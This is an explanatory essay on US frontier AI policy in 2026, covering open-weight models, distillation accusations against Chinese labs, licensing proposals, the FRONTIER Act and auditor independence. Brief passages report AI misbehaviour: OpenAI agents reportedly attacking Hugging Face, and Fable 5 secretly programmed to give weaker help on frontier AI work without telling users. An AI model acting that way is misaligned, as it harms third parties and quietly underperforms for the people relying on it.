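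Several of the signatories publish weights. Meta releases the Llama models, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, among the main open releases. Amazon published Ergo in December 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so they can earn money when customers run somebody else's open model. Opinion inside the companies is less uniform than the letter suggests. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning of "full AI communism" if most AI became open-weight.

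Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout and reported accusations that it wanted to protect its closed models from competition. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies but would not stop criminals or foreign armies.

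Critics had reason to be suspicious. In 2023 Amodei told American senators that openly released frontier models were heading down a "very dangerous path", and Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026) reports that the warning was circulating again weeks before the letter. But Amodei's three proposals in July did not include a ban. They were tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

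Such tests could still stop some open releases. Suppose an open developer and a closed developer build equally capable models that can write dangerous exploits. The closed developer can pass the test by showing that its classifiers block requests for exploits. The open developer has to assume that users will remove its safeguards, so it may fail. If the government could also block models that fail, a test that applies equally to open and closed models would in effect ban the most capable open ones.

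If open models failed the test more often because they were more dangerous, that would not show that the test is unfair. Amodei wants testing to settle whether they are more dangerous, and mentions research on training methods that might make them safer. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This would spare small developers the cost of the test, but those that build on the strongest open models could still lose access to the next one.

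The effect on open models would depend on how lawmakers defined "sufficiently capable". Under a fixed standard, open models would reach the threshold a few months after closed ones. If the tests covered only the few best models at any time, most open models would go untested, even after becoming as dangerous as the closed models that first prompted the rule.

### How Moonshot limited Kimi's hacking skills

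Open-weight developers can do most of their safety work only before they publish. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
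| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved more than twice as many as K3. Writing exploits draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of ordinary coding work, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

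One advantage of removing training data over teaching a model to refuse is that a user who disables the refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. But a skilled user could train the model further on hacking material, and an attacker could instead download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. Moonshot's restraint therefore protects the public only if other open-weight developers do something similar.

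In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, this gave the chosen partners a head start over other security firms.

Governments can also test a model between its launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days is very short for a full assessment, but a warning after the release would have come too late to keep the weights private.

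### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

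Distillation is legal in itself and very common. Frontier labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The method saves money because the new model learns from another model's finished answers, although its developer still needs a capable starting model and chips for training. At $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $390,000, while training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million by one estimate.

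### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. Some prompts were requests to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful training material. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

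Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts in a letter to senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September it accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the size of the largest campaign. That month three American security agencies made their own accusations, which MeriTalk summarises.

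| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts |
| September | Anthropic | Seven labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |
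| September | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek in February, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. Its defence of the method does not address the fake accounts.

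Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data. The number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of the gain, because a model may learn more from a few thousand well-chosen answers than from millions of routine ones.

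*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, chose to bar its researchers from distilling competitors' models, even though this would slow their progress.

### Security and commercial reasons

Anthropic gives two main security reasons for stopping these distillation campaigns. A distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and distillation lets Chinese labs partly evade the controls on advanced chips. The first reason is weaker, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model however it was trained. Anthropic's classifiers also block many dangerous answers before a distiller can collect them, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other work. The second reason is stronger, because chip controls are somewhat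 less effective if Chinese labs can make up for a shortage of chips by buying answers from other labs' models.

Labs also have a plain commercial reason to oppose distillation. They spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains. If a competitor can cheaply copy the results and give them away, the labs have less to sell and less reason to invest. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Osmonbekov (2026) asked in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* how well the company could defend its lead.

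Anthropic could support a crackdown on distillation for security or commercial reasons, so its support reveals little about its motives. Its refusal to sell Claude in China is better evidence of a sincere security concern, because it costs the company revenue. Critics also consider it hypocritical for labs that trained on other people's writing to object to copying. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This criticism weakens the labs' moral case, but it does not make the chip controls less important.

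### Customers who are accused of nothing

The labs' contracts restrict many others besides the Chinese companies. Reuters reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. A frontier lab can therefore distil its own model into a cheap product, while a customer may need permission to do the same.

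A ten-person firm that uses Claude to answer accountants' questions might want to train a small model on 20,000 of those answers to reduce its bills. The firm may have no lawyer, and could find it difficult to tell whether an accounting model "competes" with Claude. It could train on an open-weight model's answers instead, if the licence allowed it, but those answers might be worse. The restriction is easier to defend when a company wants to copy a general-purpose model and sell it than when a customer wants a cheaper tool for one task.

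Anti-fraud measures can also affect honest customers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow skill, but a start-up testing its product might send similar prompts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for start-ups, education and security research, because fraudsters often used such accounts.

Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and industry partners helped it confirm some of the February campaigns. Sharing these signs makes it harder for a banned distiller to move to another supplier. It could also spread a mistaken suspicion from one supplier to the next, so a small firm under suspicion would need a way to see the evidence and appeal. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange other security warnings, but Anthropic does not say whether small developers receive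 the signs of distillation.

Government action could matter more than the companies' contracts. Just Security recommends trade restrictions and then sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but acknowledges that the later steps would disrupt businesses that rely on Chinese AI. Another expert advised Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a company's terms. Unless lawmakers limited such a law to large-scale fraud, an accounting firm that distilled a model in breach of its supplier's terms could face prosecution.

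The industry letter defends distillation as a "widely used technique" and calls for a narrower approach, using "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Amodei agrees with that wording, so the two sides disagree less about distillation than about whether open weights make AI safer.

### A proposal to open every public model

In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Fable on the day of its release, and OpenAI would have to do the same for its Astra models. Models for internal use and research would be exempt.

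Gold believes Amodei sincerely wants to slow AI down, but expects any complex regulation to end in regulatory capture. Frontier labs would help write the rules because few others understand the technology, and they could meet each new requirement more easily than a challenger could. A one-sentence rule would give them less to influence. It would also make frontier models less profitable, since any hosting company could sell the same model. That could slow development by leaving less money for the next training run.

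Small downstream developers would gain the most, because they could run the best public models themselves and choose among competing hosts. But a small closed developer would have to give away its only product, while Google and Amazon could still earn money from their data centres.

The safety objection to open weights is serious. Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's hacking skills, and only safeguards outside the model keep users from accessing them. Publishing Fable 5's weights would have made those skills permanently available to everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that only open weights can make an AI truly belong to its user, but warns that they remove "the possibility of gatekeeping" and let criminals use the model too.

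Gold writes that his proposal has "nothing in it to game or dodge", but it exempts internal models, so a lab could get around it by keeping its best model for its own research and selling only weaker ones. The public would avoid the danger of a downloadable frontier model, but small developers would lose the access they can buy today, and the lab's private lead would grow.

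## Proposals for federal approval of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Amodei wants compulsory tests for the most capable models, both open and closed. A stricter system would also require developers to get the government's permission before releasing such a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for such a system in 2023, but OpenAI has since rejected the idea. Anthropic has proposed something close to it. The main House bill falls between the two companies' positions.

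### Altman's licensing agency

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain scale and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would check that models met them. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to use, but he preferred one based on what a model could do.

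Sam Altman proposed to protect small firms by regulating only models above a capability threshold. He told senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and that a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not would be a danger. A week later, OpenAI wrote that models below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. This would have exempted almost every small developer in 2023, but not a small company whose next model would cross the threshold.

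Among the other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of a new agency. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported an agency but warned that heavy requirements could keep out small companies while changing little else. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licences for advanced general-purpose models and for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Under the framework, which never became law, a small facial-recognition company could have needed a licence, although Altman had not proposed licensing such companies.

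That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the leading companies wanted regulatory capture "under the guise of AI safety". He compared regulating advanced AI to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they were invented. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review the same month that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He expected compulsory licences to crush innovation.

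Both men signed an open letter that Mozilla published on 31 October 2023. The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

LeCun and Ng offered no internal documents to support their accusations about motive, and both had interests of their own, since Meta gave its models away and Ng's companies built on other developers' models. Their warning about open models doesn't depend on anyone's motive. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, so a cautious regulator might have refused to license any open model that reached the threshold.

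### OpenAI's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and told its Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He asked for light federal rules and said that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very difficult.

OpenAI's commercial position changed between the two hearings. When GPT-4 had a clear lead, licences would mainly have delayed companies that were trying to catch up. By 2025 several competitors had similar models, so waiting for approval would have delayed OpenAI's own releases when it could less afford to fall behind. Salop and Scheffman's model would predict less enthusiasm from OpenAI for such a rule. But Washington had also turned against regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how close foreign competitors were, so a company with sincere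 fears about China could also have changed its mind then.

A year later, OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. CAISI would have no power to approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response.

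The evaluation would have a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would most help start-ups that cannot afford to wait, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public untested. OpenAI's proposal would therefore delay the requirement until CAISI had the expertise and capacity to do the evaluations.

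OpenAI wrote that federal rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". But it also recommended that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which could favour established labs. A challenger waiting for its first evaluation could not sell its frontier systems to those agencies, while an established lab could offer models that CAISI had already examined.

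### Amodei's case for blocking dangerous models

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, proposed a stronger government role. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party for four dangers:

- hacking;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He thinks much stricter rules may eventually be necessary, but he would not write them yet.

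Amodei did not always support federal approval of frontier models. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected AI might one day help to kill millions of people, but didn't know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents, so that lawmakers could later write narrow rules based on evidence.

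He argues that Claude Mythos Preview has now supplied that evidence by showing that a model can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He also argues that Congress may take years to act, during which AI could become far more powerful, so laws will always come too late if lawmakers wait for proof of each new danger.

The evidence is much stronger for hacking than for the other three dangers. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in writing exploits. On biological weapons, Amodei says only that he believes the risks "may soon follow", and Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. A sceptic could accept compulsory hacking tests and still oppose letting the government block a model over a danger that nobody has yet measured well. Amodei's point that legislation is slow supports setting up the testing body early, but it does not settle how much evidence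 the body should need before blocking a release.

Anthropic would have an advantage over newcomers under its own proposal because it already tests for these dangers. It would also bear some of the risk. The government took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days that June, and a permanent power to block models would apply first to the companies that build the strongest ones. A small company could still face the same tests, because Amodei's threshold depends on computing power, not revenue.

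### Three levels of duty in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered Congress a different plan on 23 July. They took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

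The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same compute threshold as California's SB 53. (The introduced version prints the number as "10✖26", which literally means 260.) It sorts these developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies.

| | Other frontier developers | Large | Very large |
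|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same, plus a safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and a fee | The same, plus continuing assessment by a government-licensed evaluator |

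Under the bill, a company moves up a level only if it meets both the revenue and the spending condition, so a lab with no sales could spend $5 billion and stay in the lowest group. Suppose a challenger spends $400 million a year on AI development and earns $30 million a year. After three years it has spent $1.2 billion and earned $90 million, so the bill counts it as large, although its revenue is far too low for the main duties in SB 53 to apply. It would then have only 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

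The bill is also harsher than SB 53 on the smallest frontier developers in one respect. California can fine only large developers, but under the federal bill any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A start-up with 50 staff could owe up to $14 million for a report two weeks late, though a court could set a lower penalty.

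Most downstream developers would have no duties of their own, because few use anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. They could still lose a product if the government restricted the model it was built on.

### Who tests, who pays and who can stop a release

Developers would run their own safety tests under the bill. A large developer's yearly auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while a very large developer's licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The evaluator would have to report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

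The legal standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This gives evaluators wide discretion, since careful people could disagree about how to weigh a useful medical model against a small chance of a pandemic.

Under the bill, developers pay their auditors and evaluators directly. Large developers also pay a fee to cover registration costs, but the bill creates no public fund for testing. This spares taxpayers and the smallest developers the expense, but the challenger in the example must pay for its audit out of its $30 million in yearly revenue.

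The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not need approval before a release. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to show its evidence. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the first order until a final one replaced it, so a start-up could have its only product suspended for six weeks before a judge reviewed the order.

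This procedure would be the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Had it been in force, officials could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, though they might have given a different reason.

| | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Amodei, 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a certain scale | Makers of the most capable models | Makers of models above a compute threshold | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with duties that grow with size |
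| Who checks | A new agency and independent experts | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | A public agency or authorised private bodies | Private auditors and licensed evaluators |
| Government's power over a release | Must license it | Can recommend changes | Can block or reverse it | Can suspend it in an emergency |

### What would happen to state laws

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard. The bill's preemption clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Lawyers could argue that "new" protects duties a state has already imposed, but the ban on enforcement suggests that it does not.

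States could still protect children, apply general consumer and privacy laws, and regulate companies that use AI. California could probably keep its whistleblower protections, which are not among the three areas. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version of the bill, whose limit on state laws would have expired after three years. The limit in the July bill has no end date. OpenAI also wants preemption, but only for frontier safety. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", because states tried the rules first and Congress would then adopt them nationally.

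Federal preemption would save the largest labs the most at first, because the three state laws place nearly all their duties on those labs. A growing company would benefit later, when it could prepare for one set of thresholds instead of several. Preemption is usually easier to defend as help for small companies, which can least afford to follow 50 state laws.

The preemption clause would also benefit small developers, because it protects every AI developer, including those below the federal threshold. If a start-up trained a dangerous model for $6 million, federal law would not require it to publish any risk tests, and no state could require it either. The Commerce Department could not close this gap, since the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them. The exemption would help small developers compete, but the public would depend on Congress to notice the danger and pass another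 law.

In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding government safety standards, independent audits of models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Such a minimum would let states respond to new dangers sooner. It would also bring back the cost of complying with different states' rules, which would be a heavier burden for a company just above the thresholds than for Google.

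### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors and has moved slowly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

On 16 September, ten House members, including Obernolte, urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

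Two of the ten, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline for another bill with the Republican Celeste Maloy in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How approval can favour large firms without lobbying

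*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a possible approval system for frontier AI. A developer would need permission before a very large training run and again before release, with evidence to support each application. Salvador would apply this only to the largest projects. Such a system can favour large firms even if none of them tries to influence it, because they can more easily bear the cost of testing and the wait for a decision, and because regulators may process applications from experienced applicants faster.

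A developer has to pay for testing before a new model brings in any revenue. If the model fails, the developer also has to pay for fixing and retesting it. A large lab can cover these costs from sales of its other models, while a start-up may have to raise more money from investors who know that its model failed.

Queues have a similar effect. Suppose an agency examines one model at a time and takes 30 days for each. Four large labs apply one morning, and a start-up applies that afternoon. The start-up waits 120 days for its turn and another 30 for its result. If it spends $10 million a month on staff and computing power, it will spend about $50 million over those five months.

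Large labs release more versions, so they take up more of the evaluation queue. OpenAI proposes defining which changes are big enough to need a new evaluation. This would shorten the queue for everyone, but an established lab could release many small updates without waiting, while a newcomer's first frontier model would always need the full evaluation.

Experienced applicants may get faster decisions because the regulator knows more about them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made this argument about drug approval in *Protection without Capture* (2004). A regulator that wants to avoid mistakes will reasonably ask for more evidence from a company it has never dealt with.

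Suppose a regulator approves a model once the chance that it is dangerous falls below 1%, and each round of tests catches half of all dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Based on past applications, the regulator starts with a 5% chance of danger for a well-known lab's model and 20% for a start-up's, or odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. Each round a model passes halves its odds of being dangerous, which must fall below 1 to 99 for approval. The well-known lab's model therefore has to pass three rounds and the start-up's five.

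| Clean rounds | Odds of danger, known lab | Odds of danger, start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 76 | 1 to 16 |
| 3 | 1 to 152 (approved) | 1 to 32 |
| 5 | – | 1 to 128 (approved) |

At two weeks per round, the lab waits six weeks and the start-up ten, even if their models are equally safe. This difference arises even though nobody has lobbied and the regulator has treated the evidence correctly. The start-up could catch up only by building a record, and it would have to survive several slow approvals to do so.

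These effects are forecasts for AI, because no country has run a formal approval system for frontier models long enough to compare large and small applicants. Once one exists, researchers could measure the delay by recording each applicant's size, number of earlier applications and days spent waiting.

### Thresholds and public money

The simplest remedy is to exempt small developers, as all four proposals do to some extent. Like the European and Californian thresholds, these exemptions do little for a challenger about to reach the frontier. If a regulator lowered a compute threshold to cover dangerous models that are cheap to train, many more small applicants would join the queue for approval.

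The government could instead pay for the tests. If CAISI ran them, a small developer would avoid the tester's bill but would still need engineers to prepare the model and answer questions. The Food and Drug Administration already does this in part. It charges more than $4 million to review a full application for a new drug, but usually waives the fee for a small company's first application. The waiver does not cover clinical trials, which cost far more.

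A levy on revenue would charge large labs more than small ones. At 0.1%, a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue would pay $10 million, and a start-up with $50 million would pay $50,000. The agency could use the money to hire more testers, which would shorten the queue. Large labs would object that they were paying for their competitors' tests, but they would benefit if a careless competitor's model failed its test before it could cause an accident and a public backlash.

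Money alone would not remove the advantage that experienced applicants have. A regulator could reduce that advantage by publishing the evidence it accepts and by letting newcomers submit results from recognised outside testers. It could also meet first-time applicants before they train a model, so they do not discover a missing test at the end.

### Evaluators with only a few customers

Private organisations could expand testing capacity faster than a government agency could hire staff. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call such a system "regulatory markets". The government sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private organisations to work out how to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these organisations, which compete for their business. Amodei offers this as one way to organise the tests he proposes, and the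 FRONTIER Act would create a version of it for very large developers.

Competition should encourage evaluators to find cheaper and better tests, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, because developers choose and pay their evaluators. The danger is greater when there are few customers. About seven American companies appear to qualify as very large under the bill: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. If three evaluators shared that work, each would have two or three customers, and losing one could cost an evaluator half its income.

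Auditors can fail even when they depend much less on any one customer. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Public regulators have had similar trouble. The FAA, which Amodei cites as an example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Congress tightened the rules after two crashes killed 346 people.

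The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The Commerce Department could also order a second assessment to check the first. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number, capacity and independence of evaluators, and on any barriers to new ones.

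Other parts of the bill weaken those protections. An evaluator would be liable for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if victims proved wilful misconduct. This makes it easier for small evaluators to enter the market, since few could insure themselves against such a claim, but it removes one reason for evaluators to be strict. The bill bars large developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of a compliance audit, but it leaves such details to later regulations for licensed evaluators, whose role is more important.

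The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

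Congress could copy most of this design by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. A lab could then no longer punish a strict evaluator by switching to another. AI models would still be harder to audit than factory pollution, because an inspector can repeat a pollution reading in an hour, while two competent teams may reach different conclusions about whether a model could escape control. Random assignment would also be difficult with only three evaluators, especially if just one understood a particular kind of model.

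Small developers could be left out of such a market even if the evaluators were honest. Evaluators would build their methods around the closed models of their largest customers and might have no good way to assess an open-weight model. If lawmakers later extended the requirement to smaller companies, those companies would compete with Google for the same few experts. Licence terms could prevent the worst of these problems by requiring each evaluator to reserve some capacity for first-time applicants at a published price.

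## Lobbying, campaign money and the charge of regulatory capture

Frontier labs lobby Congress over bills such as the FRONTIER Act, and some of their executives and investors fund election campaigns. Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture because it asks for stricter rules than its competitors do. Others accuse the industry of using its influence to keep AI rules weak.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

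The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and admitting that he was deeply afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. California had adopted SB 53, with Anthropic's support, two weeks earlier.

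Amodei replied in a statement on 21 October that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the law exempts companies below its revenue threshold, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

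The exemption is the strongest part of his reply, because it removes most of the burden that Sacks complained about. The argument about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could value the start-ups that buy Claude and still want to hinder the few that train competing models. Sacks overstated Anthropic's role in SB 53. Advocacy groups sponsored the law, though Anthropic says its safety framework helped inform it.

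In July 2026 Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made a longer version of the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Amodei's proposals to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generics could not afford. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent safety tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. If the tests also held back open models, he said, small firms would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

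Miller's point about open models is serious, because the developers of the most capable ones might be unable to pass Amodei's tests. His example of a ten-person start-up is poor, since Amodei would exempt less capable models and a company that small could rarely afford to train a more capable one. Miller also objects to controls on chip exports, but mainly because they pushed China to build its own chip industry, which is a reason to think the controls failed rather than evidence of regulatory capture.

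### What would each motive predict?

A lab might lobby for rules that burden its competitors, for weak rules or none, or for rules that it sincerely thinks necessary but that may also favour it. These motives should lead it to take different positions:

| | Wants to burden competitors | Wants weak rules or none | Sincerely wants safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Low enough to cover challengers | High enough to leave out the lab itself | Set where the danger begins, even if that covers the lab |
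| Exemptions | Few for small developers | Broad, including for large labs | For developers whose models pose little danger |
| Bills | Supports strict rules that match its own practice | Opposes binding rules, or wants a weak federal law to override the states | Supports rules that could cost it sales or stop its own releases |

The labs' public record gives little support to the idea that they want to burden small companies. Altman's 2023 licensing plan, OpenAI's 2026 proposal and Amodei's proposal would all spare small developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a bill that a lab trying to hold back well-funded challengers might have welcomed.

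A narrower version of the accusation is harder to dismiss. Amodei's threshold depends on computing power, so it would cover a challenger that had trained a frontier model but had few sales. Anthropic also programmed Fable 5, without telling users, to give weaker help with frontier AI development. That was a product decision rather than lobbying, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to hinder other developers when it saw a safety reason.

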